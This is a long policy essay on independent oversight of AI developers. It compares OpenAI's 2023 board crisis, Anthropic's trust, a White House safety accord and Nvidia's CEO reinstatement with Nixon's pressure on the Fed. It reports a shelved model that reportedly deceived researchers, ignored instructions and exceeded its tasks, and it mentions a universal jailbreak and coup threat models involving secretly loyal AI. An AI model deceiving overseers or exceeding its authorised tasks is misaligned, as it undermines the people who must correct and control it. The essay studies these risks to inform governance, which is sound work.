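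Sutskever testified in October 2025 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said he had written a 52-page memorandum about Altman at the request of the outside directors, relying largely on material from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He had considered removing Altman for at least a year but had waited until most of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman, which became possible after three directors left earlier in 2023. Sutskever also said that the process was rushed and the board inexperienced, and that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way.

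The law firm WilmerHale carried out the investigation, and OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. After reviewing more than 30,000 documents, the lawyers found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. They attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. They found that the directors had acted without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to answer. Altman rejoined the board and said he should have handled his dispute with one former director, evidently Toner, with "more grace and care".

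Toner and McCauley replied in *The Economist* that companies like OpenAI cannot reliably govern themselves under pressure to make a profit. Taylor and Summers answered in the same magazine that the review had rejected the idea that safety concerns made the dismissal necessary. Their argument has some weight, but they had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back, they oversaw the review, and OpenAI published only a summary of it. The summary is also consistent with Toner's main complaint, because a board cannot oversee safety if it cannot trust what the chief executive tells it, even if no particular product has alarmed it.

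The directors clearly had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but that right did not oblige anyone to keep working for OpenAI or supplying it. They might have kept more support if they had explained their decision. Eccles in 1951 and Powell in 2026 told the public specifically how they were being pressured, whereas OpenAI's directors gave their own staff almost no reasons to weigh against loyalty to Altman and the value of their shares.

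### OpenAI's structure since October 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a reorganization in which its nonprofit would give up control of the business. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and completed a revised version on 28 October. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. At that point the Foundation owned about 26 percent of the Group, Microsoft owned about 27 percent, and employees and other investors owned the rest.

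The Foundation controls the Group through its right to appoint and remove the Group's directors, which does not depend on the size of its stake. Its Safety and Security Committee, led by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, can require changes to safety measures and stop a model's release. Under the terms agreed with the attorneys general, Kolter may attend the Group's board meetings but may not be one of its directors. The terms also require the Group's directors to consider only the mission when deciding safety and security matters.

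These rules are stronger than the old board's because state officials can hold OpenAI to them. But nearly all the Foundation's directors, including Altman, also sat on the Group's board when the restructuring took effect, so they would have to use the Foundation's power of removal against themselves. The agreement addressed this only in part, by requiring that within a year at least two Foundation directors, including Kolter, not sit on the Group's board. The Foundation's wealth is also mostly its stake in the Group, so a decision that hurts the business reduces what the Foundation can spend on its charitable work.

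The agreement may not be permanent either. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) said he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify it, should the structure make it harder to sell shares to the public at a good price. OpenAI has not announced any such request. If it made one, the two attorneys general, both elected, would have to decide whether to agree.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

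On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) attributes the explanation to Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, who said the model had fallen short in tests of alignment, meaning whether it does what its developers and users intend. Citing a Wall Street Journal report, Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks.

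OpenAI presented this as a company decision, and it is unclear who made it. Kolter's committee had the power to block the release and may have used it. Alternatively, Jain's team may have recommended against the release and Altman agreed, in which case managers applied their own standard and the board's power was not needed. Either would be good news for users, but only an order against management's wishes would show that the committee can act independently.

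OpenAI also lost less by the decision than it might have, because it already had new products to sell. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more models the week before the announcement, and it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Still, Gangwar writes that the shelved model was expected to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help, and OpenAI gave up several weeks of selling it in a very competitive market. The episode is reasonable evidence that an internal safety test can stop a release when the people in charge accept the result. Altman and the board evidently did accept it, so the episode cannot show what would have happened if they had not.

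### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation too, but its founders did not think that was enough. When Anthropic introduced its Long-Term Benefit Trust, it explained that the law lets directors of such a corporation balance the public interest against profit but does not make them answer to the public. The trust is meant to supply that accountability by choosing directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that it is a "purpose trust" under Delaware law, which means it is managed for a goal rather than for particular people. Its five trustees could at first choose one of Anthropic's five directors, and their share was to grow to three of five with time or as the company raised more money. They are also entitled to advance notice of certain major decisions.

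By October 2026 the trust could choose four of seven directors, and it could stop some company decisions, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Swiss magazine's version of a Wall Street Journal article. It was not using all of that power. A writer on the forum LessWrong, loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, listed who held each seat on 7 October:

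| Who elects the director | Seats | Directors |
|---|---|---|
| Common shareholders | 2 | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei |
| Preferred shareholders (outside investors) | 1 | Yasmin Razavi |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | 4 | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan, one vacancy |

The seat had been vacant since May, when Jay Kreps resigned. For at least four months, the trust's directors held only three of the six filled seats. If the board split evenly, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, could normally break the tie. The trust was formally entitled to a majority, and management had the deciding vote in practice only because the trustees had not filled the seat. Nobody has suggested that the delay was deliberate, and no split vote is known to have occurred.

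### How Anthropic's trustees are chosen

The sitting trustees elect new ones to one-year terms "in consultation with Anthropic", according to the company's announcement of one earlier appointment. Anthropic can thus give its views on who oversees it, but it has no vote. A trustee who annoys colleagues could lose the post within months, a risk that Fed governors largely avoid because their terms are long.

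As of late October, four of the five trustee seats were filled. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, is the chair. The others are Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist; and Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014. When Anthropic (2026) announced Bernanke's appointment in July, it described the trustees as independent of management and investors because they hold no equity. Holding no equity removes the most obvious conflict of interest, which OpenAI's employees had in 2023, but a trustee could still be a friend or former colleague of the founders.

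Outsiders have also had trouble checking the rules, whereas the Fed's equivalents are in a public statute. As of 7 October, the trust agreement was not public, and neither was a separate voting agreement that loops thinks may limit whom the trustees can appoint. Loops expected that Anthropic might publish both as it prepared to sell shares.

### The founders' share

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of common stock:

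| Class | Holder | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, together at most 49.9% on general matters |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters, with a single share |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires |
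| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors |

In August The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the founders' share was meant to insulate them from pressure by outside shareholders. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg 2026) reports that each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares, and that 846.8 million shares are about 5 percent of the company. The company therefore has some 17 billion shares, of which the seven founders together own roughly a tenth. Each has pledged to give away 80 percent, after which they will together own about 2 percent of the company and still control 50.1 percent of the general vote.

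If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote their special share, its votes are split in the same proportions as those of Class A holders. The share lapses once the founders' holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The board will then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story published by KSL. Companies once used staggered terms, which the Fed's governors also have, to fend off takeovers.

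The founders cannot use their share to elect the trust's directors, so on paper the trust outranks them on the most important question. The trust could still lose that power, because others can amend the arrangement even though its share has no expiry date. Fortune reported in June that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could end the trust's role. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Loops had found no such override in the company's September charter, which still required the trust's consent to convert its special share into ordinary stock. Loops supposed that any way of dissolving the trust must be in the trust's own unpublished agreement.

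If Mowshowitz is right, a popular chief executive and a united staff could defeat Anthropic's trust as they defeated OpenAI's board, but through a legal procedure and without needing to threaten to resign. The trust would then protect the public only when management and staff disagreed. There is still a fair argument for letting them override it, because the trust is an experiment and somebody should be able to correct the trustees, who might turn out to be foolish.

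Management also takes part in ordinary board business. Because the trust elects most directors, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from having an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario's sister, on that committee. She also chairs the board. The board's safety and risk committee, by contrast, has two outside members: Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Liddell, a former official in Trump's White House.

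Anthropic also depends on money from outside investors, though they have few votes. Rijo (2026) found in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets and that Amazon has capped its stake at 12 percent. A director who wanted to delay a profitable model would have to consider whether the company might lose Google's funding, even though Google cannot vote that director out.

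The trustees have never publicly clashed with the founders. They may have influenced decisions privately, or simply agreed with the founders. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks well suited to general governance but not to AI safety, and its members' backgrounds in health, security, economics and physics partly support his view. No one knows how the trust would behave in a dispute like the one at OpenAI.

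### The White House Accord

Until 2026 the main outside pressure on these boards came from investors, employees and state officials. President Trump took a more direct part on 29 September 2026, when he brought the heads of the main American AI companies to the White House and published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is his administration's term for AI in general). *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of Elon Musk's SpaceX.

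The companies agreed to internal controls, internal and external audits, and oversight by their own boards. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes these as four layers and reports that the White House was considering whether to make them binding. They are voluntary for now. Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

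On 3 December, the White House said the six companies would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. They also set January dates for minimum control standards and board reviews, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* reports (Stan, 2026). None of these deadlines has passed, so nobody can yet say whether the companies have kept their promises.

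Auditors could help a board considerably. OpenAI's directors in 2023 relied on Altman and a few unhappy executives for information, and an outside report might have given them evidence to show the staff. Much of this depends on whom the auditors answer to. If management hires them, pays them and reads their findings first, the auditors will be in much the same position as accountants who fear losing a client.

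The accord also gives the White House a regular reason to ask companies about their safety decisions, but no statute defines what it may ask for. Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). If he can choose and dismiss its members at will, the board will have less formal independence than the Fed.

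### Nvidia's reinstatement of Jensen Huang

Nvidia designs most of the chips that AI companies use to train and run their models. It has an ordinary corporate board, on which the president has no vote.

Days later the board changed its mind. On Sunday 22 November Trump wrote on his social network that he hoped Nvidia would reinstate Huang, and on Monday the board voted unanimously to do so after "input from senior U.S. government officials" (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). Its chairman, Harvey Jones, said Huang's return was in the best interests of stockholders, employees, partners and customers.

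Trump claimed much more than that. Huamani and Madhani (2026), in *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*, quote him as saying, "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do." He would not say whether he had called in to the board's meeting but said he was "represented" there. In ABC News' *'I made the deal'* (2026), he said he had convinced the directors. Gioino (2026), in *'Totally involved'*, reports that when Trump was asked whether Nvidia's falling share price had been a factor in his push, he answered, "Probably so, but the bigger impact was the long term."

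Newsroom America's *Nvidia Board Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Pressure* (2026) relays a New York Times account of what happened in between, based on people with knowledge of the matter. According to that account, Trump asked Vice President JD Vance to speak to Huang and work with the board. Vance spoke privately with Huang over the weekend and worked to obtain two assurances the board needed: that the administration did not consider Huang a threat to national security, and that Huang was not facing criminal charges.

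| Documented | Reported by unnamed sources | Claimed by Trump |
|---|---|---|
| The board refused Huang, then reinstated him unanimously within days | Vance spoke privately with Huang and worked on assurances for the board | He convinced the board |
| Trump publicly called for the reinstatement the day before | Trump asked Vance to get involved | He was in effect represented at its meeting |
| The board cited input from the government | | The board did what his administration wanted |

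Trump had an obvious interest in taking credit, as Nixon and Shultz did when they congratulated themselves on Burns in December 1971. But the directors also had a respectable reason to change their minds, because their main worry was national security and only the government could tell them what it knew. Once it had cleared Huang, they could judge him as a businessman. Investors plainly wanted him, since the shares had their biggest rally in decades on the news.

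But the administration supplying the assurances also had power over the company. It controlled which chips Nvidia could export. The Justice Department was leading a criminal investigation into whether Nvidia's chips had reached China illegally, and the Securities and Exchange Commission was examining what the company had told investors. Trump also had a close personal relationship with Huang. Even without a threat, a director could see that refusing the president a second time might harm the company.

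The speed of the reversal suggests that the government's intervention mattered, because the board had rejected Huang's return only days before. It is uncertain how much of that intervention was information and how much was pressure. The full board gave Huang his job back while a committee of Nvidia's independent directors was still investigating whether a foreign intelligence service had targeted him.

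## Could loyalty and private contact undo an AGI board's independence?

Suppose a legislature went further than OpenAI or Anthropic and created an AGI board, a body with legal authority over a leading AGI project and insulated from the people who run the project or want to use it. Its members have long fixed terms and a separate budget, and they can block the release of a system. An argument based on Burns and Nixon holds that such a board could still lose its independence:

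1. Legal protection covers members' removal, pay and votes, but not their relationships.
2. Members depend on the project's leader, or on the head of government, for their selection, friendship, status, information or next job.
3. Private contact leaves no record that anyone else can read in time.
4. The harm from giving way appears late and has other possible causes.
5. A board can therefore keep all its powers and stop using them.

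If the first four claims are true, it follows only that the fifth is possible. Central banks are the best place to study how often it happens, because most countries have one and economists have long compared their legal independence with their conduct.

### What legal protection leaves out

The economist Carola Binder searched regular country reports by two research firms for signs that governments were pressing any of 118 central banks. Binder (2024) reports in *De Facto and De Jure Central Bank Independence* that 39 percent of the banks came under pressure at least once after 2010. About 6 percent were under pressure in an average quarter, with a peak of 14 percent in early 2019. Binder (2021) reports in *Political Pressure on Central Banks* that about 10 percent faced pressure in a given year. In more than 90 percent of cases, the government wanted easier money.

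Strong legal independence did almost nothing to prevent political pressure. Turkey's central bank scored 0.9 on a 0-to-1 legal index, higher than about 90 percent of other central banks, yet it faced pressure in 60 percent of the quarters studied. Summarizing the research, Binder adds that legal protection was associated with slightly less pressure in poorer countries. Pressure was also rarer where elections were competitive and other institutions could check the government.

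These figures do not show that the laws are useless. A government that can set interest rates itself has no need to press the central bank, so a good law may replace orders with requests and leave the number of reported cases unchanged. Nixon had to ask because he could not give the order himself. The figures also include only what analysts noticed. An analyst relying on newspapers would have classed Burns as resisting in July 1971 and would not have known about Nixon's letter that November. Binder found that inflation tends to rise after pressure even when the central bank reportedly resists. She suggests that the pressure itself damages the bank's credibility, but some of those banks may have given way in private.

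A law can restrict some relationships. When Stephen Miran took leave from the White House to sit on the Fed's Board, Senator Ruben Gallego introduced a bill to stop Fed officials from holding any other presidential appointment, even on unpaid leave (InsuranceNewsNet's *Gallego Introduces Bill to Protect Fed Independence, Prevent Dual Appointments*). Judges step aside from cases that involve their friends, and an AGI board could copy that rule. However, a chair who oversees a single project and is an old friend of its leader would have to step aside from everything, so in practice the rule would have to apply before the appointment.

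### Dependence on the people a board oversees

The best evidence on dependence concerns how officials get their jobs. Ioannidou, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *(In)dependent Central Banks*, studied 317 appointments of central bank governors in 57 countries from 1985 to 2020. They scored each new governor's independence from the government using biographies, press coverage and a survey of 262 academic economists. Many countries strengthened their central bank laws during those years, often with new rules on governors' appointment, length of term and who could dismiss them, but governors did not become more independent as a result. Where the bank also gained the power to set monetary policy by itself, reforms meant to protect the governor were associated with more political appointments.

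The paper calls this a seesaw effect: when a law blocks one way of exerting influence, politicians who still want influence use another. The effect was weaker in countries that were joining the European Union or borrowing from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), where outsiders were watching. By this reasoning, the more firmly a law protects an AGI board's members from dismissal, the more the board's opponents will care who sits on it.

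Governors considered independent when they took office also behaved more independently, and inflation was lower under them. A one-standard-deviation increase in a governor's independence was associated with inflation 0.46 percentage points lower. Ioannidou and colleagues caution that high inflation may lead to political appointments rather than result from them.

Many countries evidently avoid choosing central bank governors for loyalty. *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence*, an IMF study by Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell (2026), covers 132 changes of governor in 28 economies since 2000. Most of the advanced economies had no politically motivated changes, while in four emerging economies at least three-quarters of the changes were political. The study relied on news reports, however, so it could have counted the quiet appointment of a well-qualified friend as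 routine.

An AGI board would have further reasons to depend on the people it oversees. Few people can evaluate AGI systems, and many of those who can have worked for the leading companies or alongside their founders. A company can also offer a departing board member far more money than a government can. The board would learn about a system largely from the project that built it, much as OpenAI's directors relied on Sam Altman for information. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* warns that the chief executive of an AGI company could "outwit or collude with the Board". A leader could outwit the board by controlling the information it receives, or collude with it through a friend who chairs it.

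An official's ties to a president are a reason for concern, but they do not always make the official compliant. William McChesney Martin came to the Fed straight from Truman's Treasury and defied Johnson in 1965, and Jerome Powell resisted pressure from Trump, who had chosen him.

### Records that come too late

Nixon wanted his contact with Burns to leave few traces. In the conversation of 19 March 1971 that Hughes and colleagues transcribed, he considered having John Connally, the Treasury Secretary, arrange the three men's private meetings "so that it doesn't appear to", but did not finish the sentence. He said that if either of them saw signs in the press of a rift, he would let Burns know "through Connally or something". He also told Burns that his request for unity had nothing to do with the Fed's independence.

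Such contact can leave a record. Historians now have the tapes, Burns's diary and the White House log, but neither the public nor the FOMC could see any of them before the election.

An AI company probably leaves more records than the Nixon White House did, because its staff do so much of their work in writing. But the lawyers who investigated Altman's dismissal read such documents only after he had returned, and Ilya Sutskever did not testify about it until almost two years after the vote. Investigations and lawsuits can establish who asked for what, but they seldom do so before an AI system is in use.

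### Delayed harm and early success

Easy money takes years to do its full damage, and in the meantime it may look like a success. Bolhuis and colleagues found that after a politically motivated change of governor, short-term interest rates fell and inflation rose, but economic growth rose too. This conflicts with Drechsel's finding that presidential pressure brought the United States no gain in output. Both results may be right, because Bolhuis and colleagues measured appointments instead of contacts, and studied recent decades and mostly emerging economies.

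They also found that when a political appointee had a reputation for unorthodox views, forecasters' long-term inflation expectations rose within two years by about one percentage point more than in comparable countries. Those expectations did not change when the appointee was seen as orthodox. Burns had excellent credentials and had written a book against inflation. If investors in 1970 reasoned as forecasters do now, his friendship with Nixon would not have alarmed them much.

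The claim about delay is the least secure of the four when applied to AI. A flawed system might fail within days, and if engineers traced the failure to a test the board had waived, everyone would know who had made the mistake. The claim is more convincing for harm that accumulates. If a board accepts three weeks of testing where it used to require eight, probably nothing will go wrong, since most systems are not dangerously flawed, and three weeks will become the standard for the next system.

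### A request before an election

Imagine an AGI board with seven members, whose chair once founded a company with the project's leader. In September of an election year, the project has a new system ready. The president has promised that it will shorten the wait for veterans' medical claims, and he wants it in use before November. The board's testers ask for eight more weeks because in trials the system has twice done things nobody had authorized.

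The leader invites the chair to dinner and does not ask for anything improper. He says that no other president is likely to pay for careful work, that the alternatives are much worse, and that the newspapers will treat any delay as a quarrel between old friends. He only asks whether all eight weeks are necessary. Nixon used similar arguments on Burns in March 1971, when he named the Democrats who might replace him as president and said under them "it'll all go hog wild".

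Suppose the chair believes there is a 10 percent chance of a serious flaw, which would do harm worth 100 units, and that further tests would catch four flaws out of five before they did any harm. Eight weeks of delay cost the veterans 6 units. The expected cost of releasing the system at once is

0.10 × 100 = 10

and the expected cost of waiting is

6 + 0.10 × 0.2 × 100 = 8

so the chair should wait. The dinner can change that decision in either of two ways. The chair may dread disappointing a friend, which adds 3 units to the cost of waiting, or may come away persuaded that the chance of a flaw is only 7 percent.

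| Situation | Cost of releasing now | Cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Before the dinner | 10 | 8 |
| Disappointing a friend adds 3 units to the cost of waiting | 10 | 11 |
| The chair now puts the chance of a flaw at 7 percent | 7 | 7.4 |
| The chance of a flaw is 30 percent, and the friendship still adds 3 units | 30 | 15 |

In the two middle cases the chair decides to release the system. In the last case the danger is so obvious that the friendship makes no difference. As with Burns in December 1971, loyalty matters most when the decision is close. A chair whose estimate has moved from 10 to 7 percent will think the leader made some good points and will not feel pressured.

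The chair then telephones the other members one by one, and in October the board votes unanimously to release the system and monitor it closely. No one has threatened the members, and they still have their terms, budget and veto. If the first estimate was right, there is a nine in ten chance that nothing will go wrong. If nothing does, the chair will conclude that the testers were too cautious and find it easier to agree the next time.

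### How pressure on an AGI board would differ

Burns had to keep money easy month after month, and the FOMC could change course at any meeting, whereas a project's leader who wants one release needs only one favor. Some releases also can't be reversed, because once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), nobody can recall the copies. A company that offers a system only through its own servers can withdraw it, but can't undo what people have already done with it.

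The Fed's mistakes also appeared in the consumer price figures that a separate agency, the Bureau of Labor Statistics, published every month. By the summer of 1973, any newspaper reader could see that something had gone wrong. AI safety has no such index. The nearest equivalents are test results and accident reports, and much of that information comes from the developers. California now requires the largest developers to report serious incidents within 15 days, as Gadinis (2026) notes in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*.

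Secrecy is also likely to be greater, because companies guard their methods from rivals and governments treat some AI abilities as matters of national security. According to Gadinis, Anthropic decided in April 2026 that its most capable model was too dangerous for general release, limited it to a small group of cybersecurity partners, and widened access only after the federal government approved. There may have been excellent reasons for each step, but an outsider would find it hard to tell a technical discussion between officials and a company from a political one.

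*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that leaders have always needed other people to carry out their plans, and that those people can refuse. Nixon, for example, needed people to spread his rumors and call his bankers, and several of them later talked. The paper warns that a leader who can hand the work to AI systems no longer needs other people's consent, and that someone could build a system that is secretly loyal to one person. An AGI board would be exposed to this danger if its staff used the project's own systems to test the next system.

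The board would also benefit because people who work on AI can speak out while they still have their jobs. In September 2026 a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind publicly supported a bill to ban superintelligence, as Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. William Safire and John Ehrlichman, by contrast, published their accounts of Nixon and Burns only after they had left the White House. But endorsing a bill is easier than exposing a private favor, and few employees would hear about a dinner between the leader and the chair. Employees can also take the leader's side, as nearly all of OpenAI's did in 2023.

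Outsiders may also be watching. Gadinis describes how Britain's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release, found a universal jailbreak (a general method of getting past a model's safeguards) and published the result. British testers have no old friendship with an American chair that might make them hold back. Rival companies also have an interest in finding faults, and they can examine a system once it is public. But they cannot inspect one that a project uses only internally. A rival close behind also gives the leader a strong reason to ask for haste.

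### Would a central bank for AI be lawful, or wise?

In the United States, an AGI board might not get even the formal protection Burns had, because the Supreme Court's June 2026 exception was for the Fed. A president who could dismiss the board's members at will would have much less need to influence them through friendship or private dinners.

Sunstein (2026), in *The AI Regulatory Commission*, still sees a good argument in principle for an independent commission, perhaps with five members, because it would reduce political pressure and bring more points of view to each decision. But he doubts that Congress has the constitutional power to create one. As a substitute, he suggests that the president might publicly promise to dismiss members only for cause. No court could enforce the promise, though breaking it would be embarrassing.

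Sunstein also raises the possibility of AI companies paying for the commission. A levy set by law would be much safer than voluntary payments, which a company could threaten to stop.

Gadinis would keep the federal government out of AI oversight. He wants a board to write rules for AI companies and independent auditors to check that the companies follow them. His model is the board that writes international accounting standards, which the profession's own bodies began to write in 1973. After the US securities regulator refused to recognize those standards, the profession reorganized the board in 2001. Its members now work full-time, give up their ties to accounting firms and draw salaries from a foundation they do not control. Since 2009 a group of public regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board, but has no other power over it. More than 140 jurisdictions require the standards.

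This design deals with several kinds of dependence at once and moves the important decision to an earlier date. A leader who wants a release in October cannot easily get a friend to rewrite a standard that the board published for every company two years before. But somebody still has to judge whether a particular system meets the standard, and friendship could sway that person too. The accountants also had decades to develop their rules, while AI systems' abilities change within months.

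A narrow task can protect a board in much the same way. Cochrane (2025), in *Central Bank Independence*, argues that independence must come with accountability and limits on what a central bank may do. Binder thinks a single explicit target would give politicians less to argue with than the Fed's two goals of high employment and stable prices. An AGI board could likewise specify in advance which test results would stop a release, and commit to following them. But no one has yet found a single number that measures an AI system's safety as well as a price index measures inflation.

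Forethought tentatively favors a government-led project over a company-led one, because corporate boards were not designed to control political power and are untested at it. That criticism is fair, but in a government project the board must be able to refuse the head of government, and Burns found it hard to refuse Nixon.

### The case for private contact

Forbidding private contact between a board and the people who want something from it would be a mistake, because much of that contact is useful. Drechsel reproduces a page of Jimmy Carter's schedule for 19 July 1980, which shows a 20-minute meeting with Paul Volcker. Carter was running for reelection in a poor economy. He may have asked for lower interest rates, or he may have wanted to know what to expect.

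Private talks also let Burns press Nixon for a quick settlement on exchange rates. He could not have done this as well in public, where each remark would have moved the currency markets. An AGI board would need similar conversations, because only the government may know that a foreign power has stolen a model, and only the project's engineers may know that a test is measuring the wrong thing. Sunstein suggests that his commission might have a duty to consult the Secretaries of Defense and State in certain cases.

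On democratic grounds, a board that could halt the country's most powerful technology but listened to nobody would also be dangerous. Katz and Miran (2024) made this complaint about the Fed, calling independence without accountability "a shield to protect the status quo". Good Authority's *Can central banks and sound money survive a collapse* describes "a fine line" between pressure that undermines a central bank and healthy debate about how it does its job.

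Single conversations are easier to classify as proper or improper than private contact in general. Nixon was entitled to tell Burns that he feared a recession, and Burns was entitled to tell Nixon what the Fed expected, but not to promise him privately a particular rate of money growth. A government that wants an AGI board to give more weight to speed can change the board's mandate through legislation, or make its case in a letter that the board publishes. If a leader would not be willing to sign such a letter, the chair has reason to be suspicious of the same request made in private.

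### Seven safeguards and what they would have changed in 1971

The monetary easing of late 1971 is a useful test of the many safeguards reformers have proposed for independent officials, because historians know in unusual detail what Nixon did. A safeguard that would have made no difference to Burns is unlikely to stop a skillful leader of an AGI project from undermining its board's independence.

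A single non-renewable term, like the eight-year terms on the European Central Bank's Executive Board, would have removed Burns's hope of reappointment in 1974. But that hope probably did not control him, since he tightened policy in 1973, before Nixon decided whether to reappoint him. Such a term also would not have changed his friendship with Nixon. And an official who cannot be reappointed may start to think about the next employer, which for a member of an AGI board could easily be an AI company.

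The Mercatus Center's *Restoring the Promise of Federal Reserve Governance* recommends shorter terms for governors, because long terms discourage good candidates and leave seats empty. Nixon kept Burns uncertain about William Sherrill's seat for months, so vacancies are a weakness. But shorter terms would let each president fill more seats.

Letting members elect their own chair might have changed a good deal. The FOMC already elects its chairman, but by custom it picks the president's choice to head the Board of Governors. If the governors had been free to choose in January 1970, they might have preferred a more cautious colleague such as J. L. Robertson. They might also have chosen Burns, who was more eminent than any of them, but he would then have owed the chairmanship to them rather than to Nixon. This protection weakens as one president fills more seats, because a majority loyal to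 the president will elect a chair who is also loyal.

Cooling-off periods would have had the most certain effect. Burns moved directly from Nixon's staff to the Fed, so a required two-year gap would have kept him out in 1970. It would also have kept out Martin in 1951. Such a gap is a crude test of loyalty, and two years at Columbia would not have ended a friendship already more than a decade old. For an AGI board, a strict rule against appointing recent employees of AI companies would also exclude many of the people who understand the systems best.

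Under Article 130 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, members of the European Central Bank's decision-making bodies may not "seek or take instructions" from any government or other body, and governments commit not to try to influence them in their work. A speech published by the ECB (2026) attributes the bank's autonomy to this protection and to a political culture that values the bank's credibility. The treaty is much harder to change than an act of Congress because every member state has to agree. Nixon's threat to enlarge the Fed's Board would not have been credible under such a treaty.

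The ban on instructions would have done less, because Nixon gave Burns no orders on monetary policy, only appeals and reminders. The treaty's second rule fits the case much better, since Nixon's letters and the calls to Wall Street were attempts to influence a central banker. But nobody can object to a breach they don't know about, and Burns kept the letters to himself. The rule might still have let him end a conversation politely by saying that the law did not allow him to discuss a target. An official who already agrees with the president, though, would have no reason to use that excuse.

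Publishing the votes promptly would have changed little, because the FOMC voted unanimously on 14 December 1971. Written reasons from each member would have revealed more, because Alfred Hayes, George Clay and Robertson all had misgivings. If they had published them that week, reporters would have asked Burns why he was so eager. In the invented example, publishing the testers' request for eight weeks beside the unanimous vote would likewise change how the vote looked.

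The Fed already had its own career staff, who had no need to please Nixon, but this did not prevent the easing. Christina Romer's work suggests that the staff were even more optimistic about unemployment than the government was. Independent experts can be wrong even without political pressure. An AGI board has more to gain from its own staff, because it would otherwise have to rely on the project's tests. It would benefit most if the staff could publish their findings without the chair's permission.

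A public register of contacts would address what Nixon did more directly. If the White House had published its log each week, the FOMC would have seen that Nixon and Burns were in touch unusually often in the second half of 1971. Hayes could have asked at the December meeting what they had talked about. Producing the register would have taken little extra work, since an archivist was already keeping one. But a bare list of times would have had the same gaps as Drechsel's count, and Burns could truthfully have answered that he and Nixon had talked about gold.

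A useful register would therefore have to cover go-betweens and written messages, state what each side asked for or promised, and reach the other members before they vote. Secret information about a foreign power could go into a confidential version that only the members and an outside inspector could read. Officials could still lie or leave things out, as Burns did even in his own diary, but a false entry would clearly be an offense, unlike a friendly dinner. In the invented example, the chair would have to record that the project's leader had asked whether eight weeks were necessary, and the other six members would read the entry before the chair telephoned them.
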